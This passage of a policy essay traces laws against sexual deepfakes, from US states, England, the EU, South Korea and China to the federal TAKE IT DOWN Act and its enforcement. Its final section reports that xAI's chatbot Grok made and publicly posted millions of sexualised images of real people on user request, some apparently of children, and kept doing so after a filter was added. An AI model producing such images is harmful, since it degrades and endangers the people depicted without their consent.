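The early figures are minimums, since a list that missed Florida may have missed other states. Changing trackers probably distorts the 2024 jump only slightly, because two trackers gave similar counts. MultiState's *Most States Have Enacted Sexual Deepfake Laws* counted 27 states in June 2024, and Yanora's *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker* (2024) counted 29.

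A bigger problem is that both trackers include states whose laws protect only children. Eight of MultiState's 27 states had dealt only with AI-generated sexual images of minors, which leaves 19 with a law protecting adults. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which counts adult laws separately, had a total of 21 states in September 2024, according to *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024). Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on 20 October 2025, lists enacted laws in 46 states, 44 of which have at least one law covering adults. Mississippi and West Virginia protect only minors, and Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had passed no such law. Counting only adult laws lowers the totals, but they still rise steeply after 2023.

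### Was Swift the reason for the surge?

An average of two states a year adopted laws from 2019 to 2023, and then 22 did in one year. Ballotpedia's count of bills also rose, from an average of 28 a year to 294 in the first half of 2024. Some of that increase had nothing to do with sexual images, because the count includes bills on election deepfakes and 2024 was an election year. The year began with a faked recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

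The jump in the number of states that legislated is harder to dismiss. Ten of the 50 states passed laws in the six years before the Swift scandal, and 36 of the remaining 40 did so in the two years after it. If nothing else had changed around January 2024, this would be strong evidence for the weak version of the warning-shot theory.

But cheap image generators had changed the problem shortly before. The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024) cites more than 143,000 new deepfake videos posted in 2023, roughly ten times what Deeptrace had found online in 2019. The comparison is loose, because the first number counts one year's uploads and the second counts every video Deeptrace found. The school cases in New Jersey and Texas came in October 2023, when most state legislatures had finished for the year, so the sessions that opened in January 2024 were the first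 full ones after the school cases as well as the first after the Swift images. Annual totals therefore cannot separate the effects of the two.

The histories of individual bills provide a little evidence. In December 2023, MultiState expected more laws in 2024 and named Ohio, California and New Hampshire as states with pending bills. Indiana was the first state to pass a law on explicit deepfakes of adults in 2024, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*. Its bill had passed the state house unanimously in January, so a legislator had almost certainly filed it before the Taylor Swift images appeared. By contrast, Mulvihill's *What to know about how lawmakers are addressing deepfakes*, an Associated Press report from the week after the scandal, mentions a new Missouri bill called "The Taylor Swift Act", but all six Missouri bills on Public Citizen's list failed.

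These are only a few states, and Mulvihill also reported that the problem had received far more attention since the attack on Swift. But the number of states adding laws had already risen from one in 2022 to four in 2023, and the school cases would probably have pushed it higher in 2024 even without that attack. The attack may account for some of the 22 states, but it would be a mistake to credit it with all of them. Counting how many of the 294 bills legislators had filed before 24 January 2024 could narrow the range.

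The 14 states that followed in 2025 are harder still to attribute to the scandal. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2024, so 2025 was their first opportunity. The others could copy a growing number of statutes, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, had offered one since at least January 2024. MultiState notes that a deepfake clause is relatively easy to add to existing laws on revenge pornography or child abuse images. Nearly every state had a revenge-pornography law by then, so most legislatures could amend one, as Simon had done in Virginia. Despite the copying, the laws were not uniform. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) examined 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found a fragmented approach.

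### England and Wales: a review by experts

In 2015, it became a crime in England and Wales to disclose private sexual photographs, but only if the offender meant to cause distress and the image came at least partly from a real photograph or film. In 2019 the government asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review the law on taking, making and sharing intimate images. The commission consulted the public in 2021 and reported in July 2022. It proposed a basic offence of sharing an intimate image, including an altered one, without consent, with heavier penalties for worse motives.

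The UK government added new offences for sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, at a late stage to the Online Safety Bill, which was mainly about the duties of internet platforms. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a legal preprint on intimate deepfakes, traces the legislation from a policy paper in April 2019 through a first draft in May 2021 to royal assent on 26 October 2023. The offences cover any image "made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way" that appears to be a photograph or film. The basic offence does not depend on motive. A person who shares such an image to cause distress or for sexual gratification, or who threatens to share one, faces up to two years in prison.

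The offences came into force on 31 January 2024, while the Swift images were still in the news, but Parliament had passed them three months earlier. They grew out of general dissatisfaction with the 2015 law rather than any single victim's case, and deepfakes were one of several gaps the commission was asked to look at. The commission's review took about three years, and the bill took more than two to pass.

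The commission advised against making it a crime to create an intimate image without sharing it. The preprint argues against this advice on the grounds that people suffer when they know somebody is using a fake of them for sexual gratification, and that tolerating creation leads to more distribution. Despite the commission's advice, the Conservative government proposed a creation offence in April 2024, but the plan fell with the general election in July. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then pressed the new Labour government until it accepted an offence based on the lack of consent. Parliament included it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June.

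All this happened after the Swift scandal, so the creation offence is poor evidence that governments act without a celebrity case. It better shows that legislators can soon regret how an expert review settled a question. Ministers had still not brought the offence into force at the end of 2025.

### The European Union, South Korea and China

The European Commission proposed a directive on violence against women on 8 March 2022, and the EU adopted it on 14 May 2024. Deepfakes were a small part of the directive, which also covers female genital mutilation, forced marriage and cyberstalking. The proposal contained a deepfake clause nearly two years before the Swift images, so that scandal cannot have prompted it. Negotiators reached their deal in February 2024, when the scandal was fresh, which may have made the clause easier to defend.

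Article 5 of the directive requires member states to criminalise publicly sharing a sexual deepfake without consent. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that the provision on manipulated images applies only if the person appears to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities", so it doesn't cover a fake that only shows someone naked. This omission is serious because nudification tools had been producing such images since 2019. The clause fits the face-swapped videos of 2017 better than the abuse that was common by the time the EU adopted it. The directive also has no direct effect on offenders until each country changes its own criminal law, which member states have until June 2027 to do.

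South Korea acted much sooner, in March 2020, after a shocking event. In what became known as the Nth Room case, men used Telegram chat rooms to sell sexual images they had coerced from women and girls. A petition for action passed 100,000 signatures in February 2020, and the National Assembly responded partly by adding deepfakes to the country's special law on sexual crimes. The victims were mostly unknown to the public, and most of the images were authentic. But Korean pop singers were already frequent targets of deepfakes, so celebrities were part of the background, as they were in California.

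The 2020 law punished making a sexual deepfake with up to five years in prison, but only if the maker intended to distribute it. Watching one or keeping a copy was not a crime. In August 2024 Korean journalists and students exposed Telegram rooms, many organized by school or university, in which users traded deepfakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. About a month later, the National Assembly passed an amendment that removed the requirement of intent to distribute, raised the maximum sentence to seven years, and made it a crime to possess, buy or watch sexual deepfakes. The second scandal produced a fast and tougher response, as the warning-shot theory predicts, but the amendment was needed because the law passed after the first scandal had left so much out.

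China's rules had no comparable trigger. The internet regulator and two ministries issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* in November 2022, which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Companies that offer it must verify users' identities, label realistic output, and remove illegal content. Companies whose tools edit faces or voices must also prompt users to get the consent of the person depicted. The regulator had already required labels on AI-made video in rules from 2019, the year a face-swapping app called Zao alarmed Chinese users about their privacy. The 2022 rules continued a general programme of controlling online content, in which sexual abuse was a minor concern. A regulator that can issue binding rules without a vote in an elected legislature depends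 much less on a policy window.

### What the early routes had in common

The table gives the lag from 11 December 2017, the date of the first in-depth press report, to the law's signature or adoption.

| Law | Trigger | Date | What it covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Sponsor saw a news article | March 2019 | Malicious sharing, with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | 15 |
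| California | Actors' union campaign | October 2019 | Right to sue people who share fakes | 22 |
| South Korea | Telegram abuse scandal and petition | March 2020 | Sharing, and making with intent to share | 27 |
| China | General programme of internet rules | November 2022 | Duties on companies: labels, identity checks, consent prompts | 59 |
| England and Wales (sharing) | Expert review | October 2023 | Sharing without consent, whatever the motive; threats to share | 70 |
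| European Union | General programme on violence against women | May 2024 | Making fakes of sexual acts public | 77 |
| South Korea (amendment) | Telegram cases involving schools | October 2024 | Making without intent to share; possessing, buying, watching | 82 |
| England and Wales (creation) | Campaign in Parliament | June 2025 | Creating without consent | 90 |

All of these laws except the creation offence in England and Wales came before the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which took 89 months. Only South Korea's laws followed a sudden scandal, and the main victims were not famous.

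The governments that acted without a celebrity case already had most of a law, or a procedure for making one. Virginia only had to add a definition to an existing statute. England had a standing commission of lawyers and a large bill going through Parliament, and the EU was preparing a directive on a wider subject. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had already produced proposals before the public was alarmed. Congress had no federal law against sharing authentic intimate images that it could amend, which probably held it back more than the absence of a famous victim did.

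These examples are limited because they include only governments that acted. Most American states had a revenge-pornography law well before 2023 and could have copied Virginia's amendment, but did not. Having a statute to amend makes a law easier to pass, but somebody still has to want it. Before 2023, that usually depended on luck, such as a legislator happening to read the right article.

### Better laws, or only earlier ones?

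Most of the early laws were narrow. Virginia's law requires malice, so it does not cover a person who posts a fake for other people's sexual pleasure with no wish to harass the woman in it. California had no criminal penalty for sexual deepfakes of adults until 2024. South Korea and England both had to pass further laws to cover people who made fakes and kept them to themselves.

Waiting did not reliably produce better laws, however. The EU's directive came five years after Virginia's law and doesn't cover images that show only nudity, which Virginia's does. Three years of expert work made the sharing offence in England and Wales the best drafted of the early laws. It is based on consent and covers both nude and sexual images. By the end of 2025, English law also went further on paper than the American federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*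 (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) compares the two and notes that the American act criminalises distributing intimate images of adults but not creating or possessing them.

China's rules are the only ones in the table aimed mainly at the companies that supply the technology, which the other early laws did not regulate. But the rules are too broad. They also forbid using deep synthesis to harm the nation's image or spread fake news, and a government can use such language against satire and criticism.

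The evidence is thinnest on enforcement. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found no directly relevant case law in England by July 2025, almost two years after the Online Safety Act passed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three forums that host sexual deepfakes. They used activity in other pornographic sections of each site to estimate how the deepfake sections would have developed without the US House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes a week later. Posts and requests rose on all three sites relative to that estimate, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone was taking material down.

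The study was designed to measure those two American events, not to test British law. But the sites' users kept posting after Ofcom, the British regulator, began enforcing the Online Safety Act's duties on such websites in March 2025 and sent formal demands for information to two of the three.

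## Was the federal law proportionate to the harm?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was a late and partial response to sexual deepfakes. It made publishing them a federal crime and gave victims a quick way to have them removed. But it is too weak in several respects. Creating a deepfake of an adult is still not a federal crime, companies that sell nudification tools can mostly keep operating, and the Act gives victims no right to sue. The removal rule is also too broad, because it has almost no protection against false reports and so puts lawful speech at risk. Prosecutors have used the Act against a few prolific offenders, but there is no good evidence yet that the abuse has declined.

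### What the Act makes a crime

The criminal part of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* took effect when President Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025. It covers both authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered with software. An image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic one.

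To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it using an online service;
- the person depicted did not consent to its publication;
- it does not show something that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting;
- it does not show a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

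The federal offence is broader than Virginia's early law, which requires malice, because either intent to harm or actual harm is enough. Someone who posts a fake of a woman for other people's sexual pleasure, with no wish to hurt her, commits the federal crime if she suffers harm.

When the image shows a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent or any harm, but they must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify somebody's sexual desire. The offence excludes child pornography, which older federal laws already cover, so it matters mainly for nude images of children that fall outside those laws' definitions.

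The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Image | Publishing it | Threatening to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic, of an adult | 2 years | 2 years |
| Authentic, of a minor | 3 years | 3 years |
| Fake, of an adult | 2 years | 18 months |
| Fake, of a minor | 3 years | 30 months |

A court must also order anyone it convicts of publishing to pay restitution to the victim and to forfeit the material and any proceeds.

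The Act's wording could create two loopholes. A defendant might argue that a prominent "fake" label makes an image distinguishable from an authentic one, and the Act does not rule that argument out. The Act also exempts people who publish intimate images of themselves. This exception was presumably meant to protect people who share their own pictures, but read literally, it could also protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner.

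### The 48-hour rule

The second part of the Act applies to "covered platforms". These are public websites and apps that mainly host users' material, or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are services, such as news sites, that mainly carry content they choose themselves.

A covered platform must give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image published without their consent. Within 48 hours of a valid request, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces these requirements. Congress extended the FTC's usual authority to cover non-profit organisations.

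Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the removal duty began on 19 May 2026. That was 101 months after the first in-depth press report on deepfakes and almost 28 months after the fakes of Taylor Swift reached X. A year was generous to the largest companies, which already handled removal requests under a 1998 copyright law. The Act was even slower than its signing date suggests, because the part that would have helped Elliston Berry most took effect last.

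### An invented case

Suppose Ben uses an app to turn a social media photo of Maya, who is 22, into a fake nude. He has not yet broken the Act. He then sends the picture to his friend Luke in a direct message, and it is unclear whether that counts as publishing. The Congressional Research Service's legal summary, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), notes that the Act does not define "publish". The word ordinarily means making something known to the public, which would exclude a message to one person. One federal court has treated Twitter direct messages as publishing under a different section of the same statute, but courts tend to resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

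Luke posts the picture on a public page, where Maya's colleagues see it. He has probably committed a crime, even if he thought it was funny, because the post damaged her reputation.

Maya must send the platform a signed removal request with the image's location, her contact details, and a good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also try to find and remove known identical copies, but if another user has cropped the picture or added a caption, Maya may have to find that version and report it herself.

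If the platform does nothing, Maya can complain to the FTC through its website for such reports, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, but it does not have to take up her complaint, and the Act gives her no claim to the money.

Maya will get restitution if prosecutors charge Luke and win. Otherwise she must sue under another law. The 2022 federal right to sue over intimate images may or may not cover fakes, and the Congressional Research Service finds that the new Act supports both readings. The Act could suggest that a forgery is one type of "intimate visual depiction", the term in the 2022 law, or that Congress treats the two as separate. The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue under federal law. Until it passes, her chances of compensation depend heavily on whether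 her state lets victims sue over deepfakes.

The removal rule has the same ambiguity. It mentions intimate visual depictions but not forgeries, so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. That argument is weak because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC plainly thinks fakes are covered.

If Maya were 16, Luke could face three years in prison instead of two. She could also use a separate service, also called Take It Down, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs for people who appear in intimate images from before they turned 18. The service is available in more than 30 languages, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*.

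The procedure has gaps, but it is a large improvement on what Berry had. If the platform obeys the law, Maya can get the images removed by submitting a form, without a senator's help.

### Creation and the companies that sell the tools

Congress had respectable reasons not to make creating a fake a crime in itself. A picture that never leaves its maker's phone does less harm than one that a woman's colleagues have seen, and punishing people for private images raises harder questions about free speech and police searches. England's Law Commission also advised against a creation offence, although Parliament later introduced one. The American Act applies to a maker who threatens to publish, so it covers blackmail, but it does not help a woman who discovers that a colleague has made dozens of fakes of her and kept them to himself.

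The omission of toolmakers is harder to defend, because they supply many offenders, and imprisoning one offender does not take the tools away from the others. James Strahler, an Ohio man who became the first person convicted under the Act, had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

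The FTC has tried to apply the removal rule to these companies. On 20 May 2026, the day after the duty began, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites that appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. In its template for the letters, the FTC describes each site as a covered platform. This may be right for a site that displays its users' creations in a public gallery, but it is more doubtful for one that only gives each customer a picture. A court would have to decide that doing so amounts to making nonconsensual images available in the course of business.

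Even if the agency wins that argument, it may gain little, because a nudification site could comply by adding a request form and removing any image a victim identified, while continuing to sell fake nudes. Most victims would not know that a customer had uploaded their photograph, so they would have nothing to report. Legislators would need a different kind of law to stop the sale of the tools.

### Convictions, seizures and warning letters

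Strahler's case was dreadful, but it is a poor test of the Act. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he harassed at least six women with real and fake nudes, and sent one victim's co-workers a fabricated video of her having sex with her father. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how Strahler comforted one of the women as a friend while sending her anonymous messages. After local police arrested him, he stopped sending messages for about three months, then started again.

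On 7 April 2026 Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Only the last charge came from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it could cover only his final few weeks of offending, because the Act did not exist before then. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September. The Act's maximum for a fake of an adult is two years, so most of that sentence must rest on older laws. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to interpret the new offence. At trial, a defence lawyer might have asked whether all of his videos met the Act's definition of a forgery, since one victim could tell that some were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched.

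Two cases in New York depend much more on the new law. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, prosecutors allege that Cornelius Shannon, 51, posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez, 20, posted about 113 albums depicting about 50. The images had millions of views. Some of the women Hernandez allegedly depicted were not public figures, and Beck reports that one album used graduation pictures from a high-school yearbook. Prosecutors have not accused either man of stalking. Before May 2025, posting these albums would not in itself have been a federal crime.

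The Act has also helped the government shut down websites. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had reported the site, American investigators shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Such cooperation matters because many deepfake sites operate from abroad.

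Two later operations depended less on the Act, and may not have depended on it at all. In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 sites that used the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Bragg is a state prosecutor, and New York has its own deepfake law. In October, the FBI and French authorities seized two sites that distributed child sexual abuse material along with deepfakes (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). Laws against child sexual abuse material would have been enough to justify that operation.

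Beck counted three people whom federal prosecutors had charged under the Act by July 2026. That is very few in fourteen months for an abuse this common, though the first prosecutions under a new statute often take time. It is more significant that all three were adults accused of targeting many victims. The case that led to the Act involved a schoolboy in Texas who made fakes of nine girls, and a federal prison sentence is poorly suited to a 14-year-old. Beck doubts that prosecutors can do much about isolated cases, so ordinary victims will probably rely mostly on the removal rule.

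The FTC has so far enforced that rule mainly by writing letters. Before the deadline, its chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, of their duties, and on 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened its complaints website. The agency appears not to have sued any platform by early December, which could mean that the big platforms are obeying or that it is still building cases. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that the rule is ambiguous enough to give companies wide latitude in deciding what counts as compliance.

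The first lawsuit may also face a Section 230 defense. The Act does not specify how the two laws interact. A platform could argue that it still has immunity, and the FTC could reply that Congress implicitly made an exception. Technology companies accepted the bill partly because it left Section 230 unchanged, but that choice may make the law harder to enforce.

### False reports and missing appeals

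Critics of the Act mostly accept that publishing these images should be a crime, but they object to the removal rule. A review for the National Association of Attorneys General reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative both compared the rule unfavourably with American copyright law. Someone whose video is removed after a copyright complaint can file a counter-notice, and the complainant must then sue to keep it down. Copyright law also penalises certain false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. The Initiative's criticism carries particular weight because the group had campaigned against image-based abuse for years.

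A platform has a strong incentive to remove an image before checking whether the request is valid. It risks a penalty of up to $53,088 if it wrongly refuses a request, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose a platform thinks a request is 95% likely to be false, and that the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in ten. Refusing then has an expected cost of up to 0.05 × 0.1 × $53,088, or about $265, which is far more than a typical post is worth to the company.

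The rule also lacks the criminal offence's exception for matters of public concern. If a newspaper posted an intimate image as evidence of a politician's misconduct, the post might be legal, but the platform could still have to remove it within two days.

Some criticism overstates the removal duty, which applies only to a valid request about an intimate image. The review, for example, describes platforms as having to remove everything that anyone reports. A platform can safely ignore a politician's request to delete an ordinary news article, and the FTC can act only when a company fails to "reasonably comply". The people most exposed to false reports are those who lawfully post nudity or sexual material, such as adult performers, artists and sex educators.

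The sponsors have answered mainly by pointing to the victims. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*, Cruz said that "Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye", and Klobuchar spoke of children who had killed themselves after others shared such images. These are good reasons for removing images quickly, but they do not justify the lack of an appeal. Without delaying help for real victims, Congress could have let users challenge a removal while the image stayed offline, and could have penalised people who knowingly file false requests.

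Digital-rights advocates also worry that the Act could weaken encryption. It exempts email but not private messaging, and its description of user-generated content includes "messages". A service with end-to-end encryption cannot read what its users send, so it cannot search for copies of an image. If the Act applied to such a service, the company might weaken its encryption to avoid penalties. Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that a private messaging app may not be a "forum" at all, that the Act requires only reasonable efforts to find copies the platform knows about, and that a recipient can report an image without anyone breaking the encryption. An explicit exemption for private messaging would have removed the doubt, but it would also have left victims without a removal right in group chats, where pupils often share fakes of one another. Fixing this problem therefore involves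 a trade-off that adding an appeal would not.

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) blames these faults on haste, saying that Congress held little debate and ignored civil-liberties groups. The amendments Senator Booker secured in 2024 dealt mostly with the criminal offence, which now looks fairly safe in court. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws on intimate images, and the Congressional Research Service finds that the federal offence shares several features with them. Those state laws had no comparable removal rule, so judges have less to guide them on that part of the Act. If they strike down the removal rule, the criminal offence will survive, because the Act provides that the rest of it stays in force if one part is struck down.

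### Did the harm fall?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity rose on three forums, which is the most direct evidence on this question. The finding is discouraging, but it covers a period before the removal duty began. The House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes also came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and some of the increase may be MrDeepFakes users looking for a new site. When the study ended, the criminal offence was four months old and prosecutors had not yet convicted anybody under it.

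Of the three sites, one honours neither copyright complaints nor TAKE IT DOWN requests, to the researchers' knowledge. Another publishes legal contact details and keeps a list of models and publishers whose material it will not host. The third, the message board 4chan, explains how to submit requests under the Act, although the researchers call compliance there "tricky". A fine does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad who ignores American law, so the removal rule will probably do more to keep fakes off mainstream platforms than to remove them from the sites that specialise in them.

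The closure of MrDeepFakes is weak evidence that the Act worked. The site went offline in early May 2025, after the House vote but before the president signed the bill, so nobody could have enforced the law against it. Its operators or suppliers may have acted because they expected the law, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

There is more reason for hope on large platforms. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes a University of Michigan test of how X responded to reports of AI-generated nude images. X removed the images far faster when the complaint cited copyright law than when it cited the company's own policy on nonconsensual nudity. So X could remove such images quickly when it had a legal reason to, and the Act now gives it one for every victim, including those who do not own the copyright in the original photograph.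 The test took place before the new duty began, so it suggests that the Act will speed up removal but does not measure the Act's effect. Repeating the test now would be one of the best ways to find out whether the law works.

Checks of platforms' reporting forms are easier but less informative. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed the forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. Such a check can show whether a victim can file a request, but not how long the image stays up afterwards. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* therefore asks companies to publish figures on the requests they receive under the Act. These figures would be most useful if they included removal times and how many requests turned out to be false, because they would then also help settle the argument about abuse.

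Nudification tools remained easy to find more than a year after the Act became law. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps from their stores, and Beck describes ads for such tools on social media and the largest pornography sites. This shows that the tools are available, but not how many people use them. Traffic and income are better measures of use, and the 24 million visitors to undressing sites in September 2023 are a baseline. But even a steep fall from that figure would be weak evidence of the Act's effect, because the Act still allows people to make fakes of adults. App stores, payment companies and search engines can also cut off a site's customers without any change in federal law, and customers who switch to a general AI model are no longer counted.

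Surveys of pupils can detect fakes that circulate only in private chats, which counts of public websites miss. But pupils who have heard more about deepfakes may report more of them even if the number has not changed. Reports to child-protection hotlines are even harder to interpret. They increase when companies search more thoroughly, so a rise could mean more abuse or better detection, and many concern images that were illegal long before 2025.

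Thirty-six states passed their first laws on sexual deepfakes in 2024 and 2025, so even if these national figures showed a fall in abuse after May 2025, it could be due to the states instead of Congress. The effect of the removal duty is easier to isolate because the duty began everywhere on a single day. If the Act is working, the time platforms take to remove reported images should have dropped sharply around 19 May 2026, especially on platforms that used to ignore complaints.

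## Did the Grok image scandal bring stronger rules?

The scandal brought stronger rules in Europe, but by early December 2026 the United States still had no new federal law. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had owned X since March 2025. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. This case tests the warning-shot theory better than the Swift case for two reasons. One identifiable company had made the tool and ran the site where the images appeared, so regulators did not have to pursue anonymous users. The United States, Britain and the EU also already had laws on sexual deepfakes that legislators could build on.

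### How many images Grok made

X users could reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or take her clothes off. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. With earlier nudification tools, users had to post the fake elsewhere themselves.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, published the largest estimate of Grok's sexualised images in January 2026. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of software. About 65% were sexualised, which implies some 3 million such images in eleven days. The group estimated that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated more cautiously that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images produced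 over nine days in the same period, or 41%, were sexualised pictures of women.

With a sample of 20,000, the chance error on the 65% is less than one percentage point either way, so the gap between the two estimates comes mostly from what each team counted. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, which gives a margin of error of roughly a fifth of the figure in each direction. Judging age from appearance adds further uncertainty.

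The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes, and it did not examine what users had asked for. Its total may therefore include consenting adults, people who don't exist, and people who were wearing a bikini in the original photograph. But even if only one in twenty of the 3 million images was a fake nude of a real person, Grok made about 150,000 of them in eleven days, more than Ajder and colleagues found on the Telegram bot's public channels after a year.

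The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it usually doesn't cover a fake image of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if the image humiliates her. Only part of the Act was in force at the time, because its removal requirement did not begin until more than four months after the scandal.

### What xAI changed

X first blamed its users. At the start of January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but the company was now charging for the feature. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even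 for subscribers.

The restrictions came quickly, about two weeks after the flood of images began. Indonesia had blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Regulators' threats therefore probably contributed to the second restriction, though bad publicity alone might have been enough. Uber suspended its road tests the day after the fatal crash in Tempe, and xAI, though slower, also reacted quickly after being named in an incident. But Uber stopped its tests altogether, while xAI kept Grok running with a filter. When Reuters journalists tried the filter in the following weeks, Grok still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, including some in which they said the subject had not agreed.

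xAI has continued to treat the problem as one of misuse by customers. By October it was telling a federal appeals court that its Grok Imagine tool had "rigorous protections", and it had begun to sue users who it said were evading them, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

### The Senate voted within weeks and the House did not vote at all

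On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate could act this quickly because it had passed an earlier version in 2024, so the scandal helps explain the timing of the vote but not the content of the bill.

The DEFIANCE Act only partly fits the Grok case. Its sponsors aimed it at individual makers and distributors, and the technology policy group ITIF praised it for targeting them rather than platforms, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks members' positions. A woman whom Grok had undressed in an image could sue the user who requested it, if she could identify him. The bill sets damages at $150,000 in an ordinary case, which might deter a user with savings. A court would have to decide whether xAI itself had "knowingly" made the image. Given the bill's focus on individuals, it is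 unsurprising that OpenAI supported it in November.

By July 2026 the bill had nearly 60 House co-sponsors from both parties, but no vote was expected soon. Edwards (2026), in *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill*, relays a Politico report in which four people working closely on the bill said Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a victory. Ocasio-Cortez, who led the bill in the House with Florida Republican Laurel Lee, had not ruled out running for president in 2028. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" but acknowledged that no committee action was planned.

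*AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reported that Ocasio-Cortez gave the same explanation in a broadcast interview that month. She is an interested party, as are four unnamed people who want the bill to pass. Lee's reaction is better evidence, because a Republican has little to gain from lending credence to a story that embarrasses her own leaders. She told Politico that she had "growing concern" about the delay and that such a consideration should not prevent a vote.

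The House also failed to pass the 2024 version, when a presidential campaign by Ocasio-Cortez was a more distant prospect. That could reflect an older hostility to her or an objection to the bill itself. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued in 2024 that it would expose platforms to a great many lawsuits, and some House Republicans may agree, though they have not said so publicly. Semblen, which classifies members only by their own words, had found nobody now serving in Congress who was on record against the bill.

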